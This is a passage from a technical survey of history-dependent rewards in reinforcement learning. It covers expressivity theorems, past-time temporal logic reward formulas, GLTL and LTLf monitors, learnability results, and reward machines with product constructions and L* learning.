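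The agent can often keep a record of past events itself. Gaon and Brafman note that the variables added to the state usually change in a fixed way with each event, even where the rest of the world is random. For example, a robot can set a variable when it hears a request and clear it after the delivery. This fails if the robot can't hear the request or mistakes another remark for one.

Finally, a richer state description increases the number of states. One mark at most doubles it, and k separate marks can multiply it by 2ᵏ. A robot that must visit 20 rooms in any order may need a mark for each room, which gives about a million versions of every location. If the order is fixed, the state only needs a count of the rooms completed so far, which gives 21 versions. Rules about time can require more states than rules about order. For example, enforcing an eight-hour gap between pills to the nearest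 minute requires a timer with about 480 values.

An agent that learns separately in each state has to relearn the building for every setting of the memory. Using the whole history as the state would be far worse, because two possible moves at each step give more than a million histories after 20 steps.

### What the expressivity theorems prove

Beyond the corridor example, several papers address the more general question of which goals a Markov reward can express. They respond to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the conjecture that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal.

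In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward expresses the task if the returns from the starting state put the policies or trajectories in the right order. For each definition, they prove that there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward can express.

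One of their examples has two states with two actions in each, 1 and 2. Policies are written as two digits, so policy 12 takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The designer wants 11, 12 and 21 to be equally good and rejects only 22. For simplicity, suppose every action takes the agent to the other state. Policies 11 and 21 differ only in the first state, so if they earn the same total reward, both actions must give the same reward in that state. Comparing 11 and 12 shows that the same is true in the second state. Policy 22 therefore earns as much as the other three, and the designer can't reject it.

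This example depends on requiring an exact tie. If the designer requires only that each acceptable policy beat 22, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough. Abel and colleagues note this themselves and treat the looser requirement as a separate case.

A second example survives the change. Suppose the designer accepts only 12 and 21, so the agent must take a different action in each state. Write x₁ and x₂ for the rewards of the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ for those in the second. Over the first two steps, the returns are:

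Acceptable: x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁

Unacceptable: x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂

Each pair has the same sum, x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂). The two acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

This is the closest of their examples to an ordered task, because the right second action depends on the first. If the state recorded the first action, the reward for the second could depend on it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) resolved the example this way in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

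The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that the designer can't change its state description, and that policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. The comparison also doesn't account for how easily an agent can learn from a given reward. The fixed state description matters most here, because the standard reply is to change it. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that history-based rewards raise the question of whether the state must change as well, and leave it to later work.

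Within these limits, the failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm requires a full description of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

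*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as a claim about any finite environment, but the original proves only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. The broader claim fails in a world with one state and two actions, where the designer can express any set of acceptable actions by rewarding each action in the set with 1 and any other with 0.

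### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues start from what the designer prefers to happen, not from policies. Their designer compares histories, and also gambles between histories, such as an even chance of one or the other. They use four standard axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good.
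- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it is.

Under these axioms, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and the designer prefers gambles with higher expected utility. A history-dependent reward then always exists. When event t follows history h, the designer pays the change in utility:

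r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These payments add up to the utility of the whole history, but the designer generally needs a complete record of the past to calculate them.

For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. They prove that all five hold exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from event to event, such that

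u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here the event t comes first and the rest of the history, h, follows. The theorem has also been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The corridor proof follows directly from the equation. Let t be the visit to A and h the visit to B. Neither visit is worth anything alone, so r(t) = 0 and u(h) = 0. A followed by B is therefore worth 0 + γ(t) × 0 = 0, whatever the discount. A designer who values only that sequence satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth.

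The "memoryless" axiom, which Bowling and colleagues take from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, is a related condition that is easier to apply in practice. Under this axiom, putting the same event before two courses never changes which one the designer prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, it is equivalent to a version of the fifth that allows discounts above 1. A designer can therefore ask whether any earlier event would reverse a preference between two ways of continuing. In the coffee robot example, a request reverses the preference from staying put to delivering.

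The fifth axiom also depends on what counts as an event. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent does, and suggest that the designer's states could include a finite memory of the task. With that memory, "enter B with the mark set" and "enter B without it" are different events, so the designer can reward them differently.

Economists have approached the same problem from the opposite direction. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences that may depend on the entire history and gives axioms under which a decision maker can still evaluate plans one period at a time. One axiom is that the decision maker always agrees with his future self once the next state is known. The paper then builds on this result to replace the full history with a smaller state.

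### Limits that have little to do with order

Several published results concern goals other than ordered sub-tasks. The table shows which limits involve the order of steps and whether a memory of the current episode removes them.

| What the designer wants | About order? | Does memory remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for B only after A | yes | yes |
| Accept only policies 12 and 21 | only if one action follows the other | yes |
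| Make 11, 12 and 21 tie and reject 22 | no | yes, and so does dropping the exact tie |
| Rank policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches | no | no |
| Avoid risk in the total reward | no | often, with a running total |
| Judge a policy by the worse of two averages | no | no |
| Keep a return to the start possible | no | not by itself |

Abel and colleagues also give the example with the unreachable state. Two policies that differ only in such a state produce the same histories, so no record of events can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences between such policies by assumption, which seems reasonable if the designer cares about what happens.

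The last three rows come mainly from Skalse and Abate. They define a task as a complete ranking of policies, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Under this definition, they find that Markov rewards can't express most tasks in three classes.

In one class of tasks, the designer cares about risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A Markov reward on the original states generally can't express this caution. If a utility function over the total reward describes the caution, the state can include a running total, and the reward can be the change in utility, as in the formula above. The agent then has to track the total, which takes more memory than a single mark.

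Memory doesn't help with some combinations of objectives. Suppose there are two kinds of reward, and the designer judges each policy by whichever of its two average totals is lower. A policy that collects only the first kind scores 0, and so does one that collects only the second. Tossing a coin between them scores more than 0, because both averages are then positive. But under any single reward, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so no single reward can rank it above both, even if that reward uses the whole history. Bowling and colleagues find a similar conflict when a designer maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

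The remaining class of tasks depends on what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A list of the agent's past actions doesn't show whether it can get back, because that also depends on how the world works.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects to the axioms themselves. Completeness, for instance, requires the designer to compare every pair of experiences, even ones as different as a walk on the beach and breakfast. The paper advises researchers to stay open to other ways of describing goals. This is a serious criticism of the reward hypothesis as a theory of everything people want, but it barely applies to a reward for delivering coffee on request, because the designer knows which outcome is better.

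In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective. They find that reward machines, temporal logic and several other methods can each express some task that the others can't. They also argue that no method is both very expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

Their comparison keeps the original states and considers only policies that depend on the current state. A reward machine in their sense gives memory to the reward but not to the agent, as in the coffee calculation. The limits they find therefore aren't an objection to the standard reply, in which the agent can also observe the memory.

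## Stating exactly which sequence earns the reward

An agent with a perfect memory can still learn the wrong behaviour if its designer is vague about which sequence of events earns the reward. For example, "reward the robot for getting the kitchen clean" could mean rewarding it at every step while the kitchen is clean, only the first time the kitchen becomes clean, or at most once an hour. To avoid this ambiguity, Bacchus and colleagues defined rewards with formulas in a temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time.

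### A logic of the past

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, began as a language for specifying how computer programs should behave. Its operators look ahead: a condition holds at the next step, always from now on, eventually, or until something else happens. Bacchus and colleagues used its mirror image, PLTL, whose operators look back. A PLTL formula is true or false of a history, as seen from the latest state. In words instead of symbols, the operators are:

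| Formula | True now if |
|---|---|
| `prev f` | there was an earlier step, and f was true one step ago |
| `once f` | f is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| `always f` | f has been true at every step so far, including now |
| `f since g` | g was true at some step, possibly this one, and f has been true at every step after it, up to and including now |

The abbreviation `recentₖ f` means that f was true during at least one of the previous k steps.

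A reward function is a list of formulas, each with an amount. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the amounts whose formulas are true. A formula without time operators, such as `G`, gives a Markov reward.

A one-word error in a formula can change which histories earn the reward. `prev f` is false at the first step for any f, because there is no earlier step. So `not prev true` is true only at the first step, and putting n copies of `prev` in front of it gives a formula that is true only n steps after the start. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* prints this formula with "false" where it needs "true". Under the paper's definitions, the printed version gives the reward n steps after the start and at every later step.

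### Readings of "achieve G"

Suppose a history has six steps, G is true at steps 2, 3 and 5, and each reward is 1. The formulas in the table come from Bacchus and colleagues.

| When the agent earns the reward | Formula | Steps 1 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| whenever G is true | `G` | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 3 |
| the first time G is true | `G and not prev once G` | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| from the first G onwards | `once G` | 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 |
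| at most once in k steps, k = 1 | `G and not recent₁ G` | 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 2 |
| at most once in k steps, k = 2 | `G and not recent₂ G` | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| when G was false at some point in the last 2 steps | `G and recent₂ not G` | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 3 |

The first rule gives the agent a reason to keep G true, because it earns more the longer G lasts. If only the first G counts, a robot can let the kitchen get dirty again without losing any reward. Giving reward at every step from the first G onwards also favours early success, but the agent then keeps earning whatever it does. To reward only the steps after the first G, the designer can use the formula `prev once G`, which gives a total of 4.

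"At most once in k steps" is ambiguous, and with k = 2 the robot's total reward here can be 0, 1 or 2 depending on the reading. The formula in the table checks when G was last true, whether or not the agent was rewarded for it, so a robot that keeps the kitchen clean forever is rewarded only once. Many people would instead count from the last reward, and the robot would then earn 1 at step 2 and again at step 5. The variant in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* requires G to have been false at each of the last k steps. It gives no reward here, because step 2 has only one step before it.

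PLTL has no formula for the rule that counts from the last reward. While G stays true, that rule gives a reward at regular intervals, for example at every third step, and PLTL can't count in this way. According to the paper, it can't even express a reward for when a condition has held at an even number of steps. PLTL can express exactly the "star-free regular" sets of histories. The designer can get round this limit by adding the time since the last reward to the state.

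Penalties raise the same question of how often to count an event. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should reach a goal without hitting a bad state, such as a collision. The first of two actions always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second leads straight to the goal, except that with probability p the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. The second action is better for any p below 1, because the first always hits a bad state and so never completes the task.

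Suppose the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ is 0.8. The clean route then has the higher return only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. At p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The risk of a slip deters the agent too much, because a slip would incur the penalty at every later step. A reward of 1 for `goal and always not bad` solves the problem because the route through the bad state earns nothing and the clean route has a positive expected return for any p below 1.

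### Sequences and requests

To reward G, then H, then I in three consecutive steps, the formula is

`prev prev G and prev H and I`

If other steps may come between them, it becomes

`I and prev once (H and prev once G)`

This formula is true when there is an I now and there was an earlier H with a G before it. In the history G, H, I, I, the strict version gives the reward only at step 3, while the looser one gives it at steps 3 and 4, because the same G and H count both times. To reward only the first completion, the designer can call the whole formula F and use `F and not prev once F`.

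Bacchus and colleagues think that goals that are always desirable are partly a leftover from classical planning. An agent that works continuously is more likely to receive requests, which it can fulfil or forget, and which may expire. Suppose someone requests coffee (C) at step 1 and the robot delivers a cup (G) at steps 2, 3 and 5.

| When the robot earns the reward | Formula | Steps 1 to 6 | Total |
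|---|---|---|---|
| every delivery after a request | `G and once C` | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 3 |
| the first delivery after a request | `G and prev (not G since C)` | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| every delivery within 2 steps | `G and recent₂ C` | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 2 |
| more for a faster delivery | `G and recent₁ C`, `G and recent₂ C`, `G and recent₃ C`, each worth 1 | 0 3 2 0 0 0 | 5 |
| the same, but for the first delivery only | add `and prev (not G since C)` to each | 0 3 0 0 0 0 | 3 |

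The graded rule adds up the rewards for the formulas that are satisfied. A cup that arrives one step after the request satisfies all three formulas, and one that arrives after three steps satisfies only the last. But the rule also rewards extra cups, so the robot earns 5 for bringing two cups quickly and 3 for bringing one.

The rule for first deliveries needs `prev` because G is true at the moment of delivery, which makes `not G since C` false unless the request arrives in that same step. With `prev`, the formula tests whether the request was still open one step earlier.

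This rule doesn't quite give one reward per request, either. If two people ask for coffee at steps 1 and 2 and the robot brings cups at steps 3 and 4, only the first cup earns a reward, because the first delivery closes both requests. Rewarding both deliveries requires counting open requests, which PLTL can't do if there is no limit on how many people may be waiting. If the office has a fixed staff, the designer can write a separate formula for each person.

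### What plain language leaves open

Most instructions about a sequence of steps leave several such choices to the reader. In the table, G is the earlier step, H is the later one, and X is a mistake.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Must the effect of G last until H? | `H and (not undone since G)` | `H and once G` |
| Does a mistake cancel G until the agent repeats it? | `H and prev (not X since G)` | `H and prev once G` |
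| Does a mistake rule out the reward for good? | `H and prev once G and always not X` | `H and prev once G` |
| Does a request C expire? | `H and recentₖ C` | `H and once C` |
| Does the reverse order count too? | `(H and prev once G) or (G and prev once H)` | `H and prev once G` |
| Does an H that comes too early spoil later ones? | `H and always (not H or prev once G)` | `H and prev once G` |
| Can G and H happen in the same step? | `H and once G` | `H and prev once G` |

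For the food-serving task, `serve and once wash` is too weak because it would still reward an agent whose hands got dirty again after washing. For surgery, "after consent" should mean that the patient signed and has not withdrawn consent since. If a surgeon operates before obtaining consent, then obtains it and operates again, the second operation is done properly, but the designer must decide whether the first one rules out any reward for it.

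Littman and colleagues give an example in which a ban ends partway through the task. A robot on a grid must reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then go to a green cell. When a wall of blue cells stands between red and green, the best policy is to go around the wall to reach red and then through it to reach green. This satisfies the formula because the ban on blue applies only until the robot reaches red. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid blue throughout would have to add that to the formula.

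To write a formula, the designer has to answer these questions. The designer can then test the formula on short histories, as in the tables above, before training begins.

### Why the formulas look back

Bacchus and colleagues chose past operators so that rewards would not depend on the future. A formula about the past is either true or false at every step, while one about the future, such as "the robot will eventually deliver coffee", may still be undecided.

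Past formulas are also easy to update. `f since g` is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and `f since g` was true one step ago. A program can therefore keep track of whether the formula is true by remembering a few truth values, which makes it possible to translate formulas into memory states.

Future operators can also describe rewards, but they need more care. Thiebaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, added a symbol, $, that means "the agent receives the reward now". The formula "always, if p then $" rewards the agent whenever p is true, and "not p until (p and $)" rewards it the first time p is true. Each formula assigns the smallest set of rewards that makes it true in every possible history.

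The same language also allows rules that nobody can apply in time. "If p is true at the next step, then $" requires a reward now for something that has not yet happened. Another formula requires either always rewarding p or always rewarding not-p, without specifying which. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* restricts designers to formulas without these defects. A program can check for them, although the check may be slow for long formulas. The paper accepts this drawback because future formulas suited planners that build only the part of the state space they need. Its authors knew of no translation for past operators that kept the state space as small without prohibitive computation. For a designer who only wants to state the reward correctly, past operators are safer.

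### Finite histories and partial credit

Many recent systems use LTLf, a version of the logic that applies future operators to finite histories. *DeepDFA* (2026), for example, uses it for a navigation task inspired by Minecraft. An episode ends after finitely many steps, so a program can evaluate "eventually G" on the history so far, where it means the same as `once G`. Rewards then no longer depend on the future.

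An LTLf formula separates good histories from bad ones, but it doesn't determine when to give the reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which a monitor gives a reward of 1 at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. For "eventually G" and the six-step history above, the total reward is 5. Evaluating the same formula only once, at the end of the episode, gives a total of 1.

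Adalat and Belardinelli also replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not f" is 1 minus the value of f, "f and g" takes the lower of the two values, "eventually f" takes the highest value of f over time, and "always f" takes the lowest. Suppose the labelling function reports how close a robot is to two places, A and B:

| Step | Closeness to A | Closeness to B | Value of "A, then B" so far |
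|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Here "A, then B" means "eventually (A and eventually B)". A true-or-false monitor would give no reward, since the robot never fully reaches either place. The graded monitor gives more reward as the robot makes progress, but order still matters, and the same three positions in reverse score only 0.3.

In the experiments, graded monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in environments where it was useful to know how close the agent was to meeting a condition. Grading makes no difference for a condition such as having a signed consent form, which is either met or not. After some mistakes, such as breaking a safety rule, the monitor gives the agent zero reward or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

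### Objectives over infinite histories

Sometimes the objective is the probability that an infinite history satisfies an LTL formula. Littman and colleagues show why this is hard to learn. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and an action leaves that state with probability q at each step. The chance of success is 1 if q is 0 and 0 if q is even slightly larger, but no finite number of trials can show that q is exactly 0.

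Their solution is geometric linear temporal logic, or GLTL, in which each time operator has a small probability e of expiring at every step. "Always g" then means that g holds until the operator expires. In the example, the chance of success becomes

e / (e + q)

With e = 0.1, increasing q from 0 to 0.001 lowers it from 1 to about 0.99, so a small error in the agent's estimate of q does little harm.

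Expiry also changes the task by favouring speed. Suppose an operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, and a robot can reach its goal by a safe route of 20 steps or by a route of 10 steps with a 5% risk of failure. The safe route succeeds before the operator expires about 82% of the time, and the risky one about 86%. The risky route is therefore better under GLTL, although the safe one would be better under ordinary LTL. The designer can reduce this effect by lowering e, but the agent then needs more accurate estimates.

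Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that only some LTL formulas can be learned with a guaranteed limit on the number of samples. The guarantee requires an algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one. The limit may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Such an algorithm exists for a formula only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Deliver coffee within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver coffee" doesn't.

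The proof uses two environments that look alike. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. Until it has seen one of these rare moves, it can only guess which action is right. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

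This limit doesn't apply to every history-dependent reward. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that an agent can learn an objective with such a guarantee if a program can calculate the objective's value to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward machines and GLTL qualify. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, for example, everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01 to the return. Discounted rewards for PLTL formulas qualify too, because a finite memory can track them. The theorem guarantees only that the number of samples is finite, and that number may be very large.

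*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that, without discounting or a deadline, an agent can still learn the best policy for any LTL formula in the limit. This guarantee is weaker because nobody can say in advance how long learning will take. The method turns the formula into a reward with finite memory and maximises its long-run average. In one example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. The long-run average of a Markov reward can't express this task, because a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same average as one that never visits.

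A deadline is the simplest way to get the stronger guarantee, but it doesn't make rare events easier to find. In the example with two environments, suppose p is 0.0001 and the agent has 100 steps to reach the goal. Even the best policy succeeds only about 1% of the time, so a policy that never succeeds is within 0.01 of the best. An algorithm can meet the guarantee at that tolerance without learning which action leads to the goal.

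## Tracking progress with a reward machine

A temporal formula defines which histories earn a reward, but during training a program has to calculate the reward at every step. A reward machine does this without rereading the whole history, by keeping a short summary of what has happened and updating it when something relevant occurs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward machines are similar to Mealy machines, an older concept in computer science, which turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs.

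### The parts of the machine

A simple reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set U of memory states
- a start state u₀, which is one of the memory states
- a set of events, such as "picked up coffee"
- a transition function δᵤ(u, e), which gives the next memory state when event e happens in memory state u
- a payment function δᵣ(u, e), which gives the reward for that event

After each action, the labelling function outputs which event has happened, if any. This section assumes that its output is always correct. If nothing relevant has happened, the memory state stays the same and the agent receives a default reward, usually zero or a small penalty.

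A machine with one memory state gives a Markov reward because it cannot record what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) also defines a more general version, in which each memory state selects a reward function instead of a number. This is useful for robots because the reward can then include a penalty for using too much force, which depends on the action as well as on progress through the task.

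### The treasure map

In the treasure hunt that Rens and Raskin work out, an agent moves around a grid and may come across a person with a treasure map. It can sell the map to one of two jewellers. It can also hire a guide or buy equipment, fetch the treasure and sell that instead. Two of the possible histories earn these rewards:

| History | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| map, guide, treasure, second jeweller | 10, 25, 90, 35 | 160 |
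| map, first jeweller, second jeweller | 10, 60, 0 | 70 |

Both histories end with a visit to the second jeweller, which earns 35 in one case and nothing in the other. The following transitions produce both rows. Each memory state is named for what the agent has done so far.

| Memory state | Event | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | map | 10 | has map |
| has map | guide | 25 | has guide |
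| has guide | treasure | 90 | has treasure |
| has treasure | second jeweller | 35 | treasure sold |
| has map | first jeweller | 60 | map sold |
| map sold | second jeweller | 0 | map sold |

The full machine also has transitions for equipment and for the other orders of events. It contains a loop because an agent that has sold the treasure can hire a guide again and fetch more.

The agent's main decision comes in the memory state "has map". Selling the map earns 60 immediately, while hiring the guide for the treasure hunt earns 25 and leads to another 125. If events are one step apart and other costs are ignored, the treasure hunt has the higher return for any discount factor γ above about 0.34. If events are five steps apart, γ must be above about 0.81.

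### Combining the machine with the environment

An ordinary learning algorithm needs a Markov reward, so the next task is to combine the environment and the machine into a single decision process, called their product. The construction has four steps:

1. Pair every state s with every memory state u. A grid of 25 cells and a machine with six memory states give 150 pairs. The agent starts in the pair (s₀, u₀).
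2. Keep the agent's actions as they are.
3. For each pair (s, u) and each action, find the states that the action can lead to. If it leads to s′ with probability p, look up the event e for that move and the new memory state u′ = δᵤ(u, e). The product then moves to (s′, u′) with the same probability p.
4. Give the reward δᵣ(u, e) for that move.

For example, suppose the agent has the map and is one step away from the guide. In the most reliable setting of Rens and Raskin's experiments, a move succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A step without an event costs 1. Moving towards the guide therefore has two possible results:

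| Next pair | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| guide's cell, has guide | 0.95 | 25 |
| same cell as before, has map | 0.05 | −1 |

The agent can't move to the pair "guide's cell, has map", because arriving at the guide's cell changes the memory state. The reward in step 4 depends on the memory state before the event, so a program that updated the memory first would wrongly look up the reward for hiring a guide when the agent already has one.

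Any policy has the same expected value in the product as in the original problem. The machine is deterministic, so each history in the environment corresponds to exactly one history in the product, with the same probability and the same rewards. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues proved this for their version of the construction. Rens and Raskin state it for reward machines, for both discounted returns and long-run average rewards.

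An algorithm can solve the product of the environment and the reward machine as an ordinary Markov decision process, and the best policy for the product is also the best for the original task. This policy depends only on the current environment state and machine state, so the agent can follow it by running the machine alongside the environment. The product may still be too large to solve.

### Deriving the memory from a formula

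A designer can invent the memory states for the treasure hunt by hand, but Bacchus and colleagues derive them automatically from a formula about the past. Their method, called regression, takes a formula and the current state and works out what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. The main rules are:

| Formula true now | What must have been true one step earlier |
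|---|---|
| a plain fact P | anything, if P holds in the current state; otherwise impossible |
| `prev f` | `f` |
| `once f` | the regression of `f`, or `once f` |
| `f since g` | the regression of `g`, or both the regression of `f` and `f since g` |

In the worked example, the agent earns a reward when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago, written `Q and prev prev P`. If Q is false now, the formula is false whatever happened earlier. If Q is true now, `prev P` must have been true one step ago, and regressing this formula again gives P one step before that. The state at that time determines whether P is true, so the process stops.

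The environment in this example has four states, one for each combination of P and Q. When Q is true, the memory must record whether P was true one step ago and whether it was true two steps ago, which gives four versions of each state. When Q is false, the agent can't earn the reward at this step, so only the value of P one step ago matters, and two versions of each state are enough. The expanded process therefore has 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 12 states.

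Bacchus and colleagues attach the reward to the state the agent arrives in. If the reward depends on the transition instead, as in a simple reward machine, eight pairs are enough, because the machine can discard the older value of P after using it to calculate the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention this as a general advantage of putting rewards on transitions.

To build the expanded process, the 1996 algorithm starts from each possible initial state and follows every possible move, adding a new version of a state only when some history leads to it. The simplest variant tracks every part of every reward formula, which multiplies the number of states by at most 2ᴸ, where L is the total length of the formulas. If some of the resulting versions always lead to the same rewards, a standard minimisation method can merge them.

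Sometimes the exponential growth is unavoidable. Rewarding an agent when P was true exactly n steps ago requires recording whether P was true at each of the last n steps. For n = 10, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible records.

### How much memory a task needs

Tracking steps that must be completed in a fixed order requires only a count of the completed steps, which takes 6 memory states for five steps. If the steps can be completed in any order, the memory must record which ones are complete, which takes 2⁵ = 32 states for the same five steps.

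Many tasks fall between these extremes. In a Minecraft-like test from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent gets a gem by collecting wood, using a workbench, collecting iron, using a toolshed and using an axe. It must do these steps in order, except that it can collect the iron at any time before it uses the toolshed.

| Order of the five steps | Memory states | Pairs on a grid of 25 cells |
|---|---|---|
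| fixed | 6 | 150 |
| iron at any time before the toolshed | 8 | 200 |
| any order | 32 | 800 |

These counts include the final memory state, in which the task is complete. Letting the agent choose when to collect the iron adds only two memory states, so a designer has little reason to impose an unnecessary order here.

### Using one experience many times

Any standard algorithm can learn in the product. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in the pair (s, u) and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it updates the estimate:

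q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves towards its new target.

On its own, this method has to relearn the way to the office in every memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this repetition by giving the learner access to the reward machine. After each real step, the learner calculates what would have happened in every other memory state and learns from all these results.

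Suppose a robot walks into the office before it has picked up any coffee. It receives no reward, but under the reward machine's rules, the same step would have earned 1 and completed the task if the robot had been carrying coffee. If the estimate for that case was 0 and α is 0.5, the update raises it to 0.5, so the robot learns something about delivering coffee before it has ever found any.

The calculated experiences are valid because the memory state doesn't affect how the environment changes. The step from s to s′ has the same probability whether or not the agent has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

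The 2018 method keeps a separate value function for each memory state, while the 2020 method uses a single function that takes the memory state as an input. The two methods are equivalent when the values are stored in a table. With neural networks they can differ, and the single function is easier to add to existing algorithms.

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their method on four tasks in a small office grid, including delivering coffee and patrolling four places in order. The method learned to do all four optimally within 50,000 steps, which was too few for ordinary Q-learning. They also tested hierarchical methods, which learn a separate policy for each sub-task. These learned quickly but settled on worse solutions, because each policy tries to finish its own sub-task as soon as possible. For example, an agent trained this way goes to the nearest coffee machine even if using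 another one would make the whole trip shorter.

In the 2020 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run back and forth between two points. With shared experience, the robot completed an average of nine laps in 1,000 steps. With a hierarchical method, it completed about six, because it reached each point at full speed and overshot before it could turn round.

Sharing experience helped much less in another task, where the robot had to pass five points along a track and received its main reward only at the last one. The robot reached the end in under 90 steps with the hierarchical method, but with shared experience it took 120 steps in some runs and performed unreliably. Sharing works best when an agent sometimes completes one sub-task while attempting another, as when a robot without coffee happens to enter the office.

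The extra learning also takes more computing time. A machine with 32 memory states requires 32 updates after every step, although a computer can do many of them in parallel.

### Learning an unknown machine by asking questions

So far, the designer has written the machine and the agent can use it. In the treasure hunt, however, the instructions on the map are in code, so the agent has to infer the rule from the rewards it receives. Rens and Raskin use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite machines. It asks two types of question:

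- A membership query asks what rewards a particular sequence of events earns.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a sequence for which the machine predicts the wrong rewards.

L* uses the answers to determine which histories need different memory states. The second jeweller pays 35 after "map, guide, treasure" but nothing after "map, first jeweller", so these two histories must lead to different states. If every continuation L* has tried yields the same rewards after two histories, it provisionally assigns them the same state.

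L* finds the smallest correct machine if the teacher answers correctly. The number of queries is at most proportional to k² + kmn², where k is the number of possible events, n is the number of memory states and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

The treasure hunter has no teacher, so it must get the answers from the environment. To answer a membership query, it tries to make the events happen in the required order and records the rewards. To test a proposed reward machine, it uses the machine to choose its actions until it receives a reward that differs from the machine's prediction.

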